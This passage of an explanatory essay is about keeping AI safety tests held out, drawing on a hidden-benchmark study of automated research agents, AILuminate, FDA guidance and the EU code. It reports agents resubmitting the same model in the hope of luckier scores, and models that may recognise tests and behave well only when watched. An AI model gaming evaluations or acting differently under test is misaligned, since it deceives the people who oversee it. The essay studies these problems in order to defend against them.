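After failing all three reserved tests, the developers have used up their error allowance. They can write a fourth test, but they can't honestly report it as though it were the first. Developers who don't know in advance how many tests they will need can give the first test half of the 5% allowance, the second a quarter, and keep halving the share so that it never runs out. The first three tests then require 368, 437 and 505 clean runs, and each later test requires about 69 more than the one before. The developers have to count every test of the same system, even if the company renames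 the project.

### A hidden benchmark for automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied parts of such a protocol to AI agents. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy, out of small language models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They knew the names of three to five benchmarks and their scores on each, but not the questions. The researchers also hid one further benchmark for each kind of misbehavior.

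Chen and colleagues kept the tests separate without relying on the agents' honesty. The hidden data belonged to a separate user account, the agents had no permission to read it, and a separate program did the scoring. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in writing, and the system locked the description so that the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to fit the result. Another AI model checked the code, and any later change required a new check.

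For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the method that did best on the known benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one, though not necessarily by as much. If the methods had made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 attempts.

How much this shows depends on how different the hidden benchmark was from the known ones. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions embedded in its data, the hidden benchmark tested an agent using tools instead of text tasks. For power seeking, it used different games from one of the known benchmarks. The researchers also chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the known ones. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so success on one wouldn't show that a method fixes the other. Variety in the known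 benchmarks also mattered, since gains from improving on just one didn't carry over.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They note that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice, so they needed another test. For this they used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and another responds to them. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every kind of misbehavior and conversation length. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the results, so any blind spot in that model could affect the whole audit.

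In a separate experiment, agents used Petri scores to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging, but 65% is a development score because the agents were optimizing for Petri. Petri can still serve as a final test in experiments that don't use it for development.

The study also shows that passing a small test can mean little. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check on following instructions used 200 prompts and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, although every one lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

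Some agents tried to get better scores without improving anything. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported method, but a developer with less monitoring could easily have published a lucky score.

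### Hidden prompts in a public benchmark

Companies can also use a hidden test that someone else maintains. One is AILuminate, a benchmark run by MLCommons that checks how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. The MLCommons guide *Technical Users* reports 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones in each language. Developers can practice until they think their model is ready, then ask for the official test.

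The online version of the practice test uses about half of the benchmark's full set of prompts. That half could be the 12,000 practice prompts out of 24,000, which would leave the official prompts hidden. If it were half of the official prompts, that would be a serious leak, but the listed number of prompts and their license suggest that it isn't.

A more definite weakness is that the online practice test and the official test use the same private evaluator, a group of AI models that grades the answers. Suppose the evaluator wrongly approves harmful advice whenever it comes with a polite warning. A developer who practices often enough could end up with a model that adds polite warnings, and the secret prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

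MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid companies from publishing practice results. This prevents a company from advertising its highest practice score as though it were official, but also from publishing a full log of its practice runs. A company could still disclose how many times it practiced, since that isn't a result. Neither the guidelines nor the technical guide limits how many times a company may take the official test or requires it to publish a poor result.

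### Rules for medical devices and general-purpose AI

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) gives more detailed advice about reusing tests. It covers software that marks possible abnormalities, such as polyps, on medical images. The guidance isn't binding, but it deals with almost every part of the protocol.

FDA recommends testing this software on independent data that developers haven't used. It discourages repeated use of the same test because the software may become tuned to it, even unintentionally. But it accepts that medical images are hard to collect, so it suggests safeguards for manufacturers that want to reuse them:

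- Draw each test at random from a larger collection that keeps growing.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how often anyone can use a case.
- Retire images from outdated equipment.
- Keep the images and individual results from the developers, who should see only summary scores.
- Log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result, including results the company didn't report.

The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for old and new cases. If software finds 95% of polyps in images from earlier tests but only 88% in new ones, its developers may have tuned it to the old images. The new images might also be harder, or the difference might be due to chance if the groups are small, but a reader who saw only the combined figure wouldn't know there was a difference to investigate.

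In its guidance on planned changes, the FDA also wants test data to come generally from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data. Testing at other sites would catch a program that had learned the quirks of one hospital's scanners, which a random split of that hospital's images would miss.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that AI companies can sign. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, explains in its summary *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe,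 or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

An independent test can still influence development, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra did, so an independent result isn't always a held-out one.

Some results need less protection because choosing the most alarming score makes the developer more cautious. Anthropic tested many snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and used the highest score in its assessment. If luck inflated that score, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Reporting the lowest score would have been the most harmful kind of peeking, because it could have made the model look safer than it is.

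### Objections to a separate test

If the final test finds that a policy overdoses patients with kidney failure, the custodian should tell the developers. The protocol allows this, and it uses up only one reserved test. Until then, the developers can learn from their own tests. Withholding the final results may still delay repairs, which can be a real burden for a company that releases a new model every couple of months, or for a small one that can't afford 1,224 realistic scenarios. Such companies can reserve fewer runs and make a weaker claim.

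Outsiders can't check a secret test, which might contain wrong answers or unrealistic scenarios, so someone other than the developers should inspect it before use. Chen and colleagues, for example, read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The custodian can also publish the grading rules and a few examples in advance, then release the whole test once it's no longer needed. If the custodian published a hash of the test beforehand, anyone could confirm that the released version is the original.

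Hidden tests also become less useful over time, even if nobody leaks them. Anthropic developed harder tests of Opus 4.6's safeguards partly because models were getting close to perfect scores on the old ones. Custodians can add new scenarios and retire old ones, but they can't make a test large enough to measure very rare failures. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, far more than anyone could write by hand or try on patients. For harms that rare, a final test can rule out only much higher rates, so developers also need other evidence, including careful monitoring after release.

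An outside custodian may not get enough access to test a model properly. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. The EU code requires adequate access, which the Future of Life Institute says can include a model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with fewer safeguards. Where outsiders can't get this, a separate team inside the company is a reasonable second choice. Under the FDA's safeguards, one group of employees runs the tests and keeps the details from the developers. Because such a team has the same employer as the developers, it should be able to publish a failure without their permission.

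Keeping the questions secret is also harder when the developer runs the model on its own computers. The official AILuminate test sends prompts to a model through a hosting service or a programming interface, so a company that hosts its own model could record them all. A custodian can forbid recording by contract or, better, run the model on computers the company doesn't control. If neither is possible, the custodian should assume each secret test works only once.

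A model may also recognize that it is in a test. Keeping the test secret helps a little because the model can't have memorized the questions, but it may still notice, as it could in any other test, that a company's emails look fake. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass all three reserved tests and then misbehave in use, and the calculation for 408 clean runs would not rule this out.

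Testers must separately deal with the possibility that a model recognizes when it is being tested. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the EU code requires companies to use methods that minimize deception by the model during tests. One approach is to make tests look like ordinary use, as OpenAI does by replaying real conversations. Another is to intervene in the model directly, as Anthropic did when it repeated some tests of Opus 4.6 while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. Neither approach can guarantee that the model behaves the same way after release, so developers should report how often it seemed to recognize the final test.

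### What developers should disclose

To judge an offline safety claim, a reader needs the following from the paper or system card:

- the exact claim, with its limit, confidence level and setting, and the date when the developers fixed it;
- the source of the training data, including any data from live use of earlier versions and anything copied from the environment, such as a termination rule;
- the number of settings, policies and checkpoints the developers tried, and how they chose the released one;
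- the number of online evaluations, who saw the results, and what changed because of them;
- the number of patients, users or bystanders exposed to unfinished versions;
- which safety tests influenced development, and which didn't;
- who kept and ran the final test, who paid for it, and how much time and access they had;
- how the final test's environments differed from those used in development and from the place where the system will work;
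- the number of independent runs and failures in the final test, and how often the system seemed to recognize it;
- every earlier final test that the system failed or the custodian declared invalid, and whether the next one was new.
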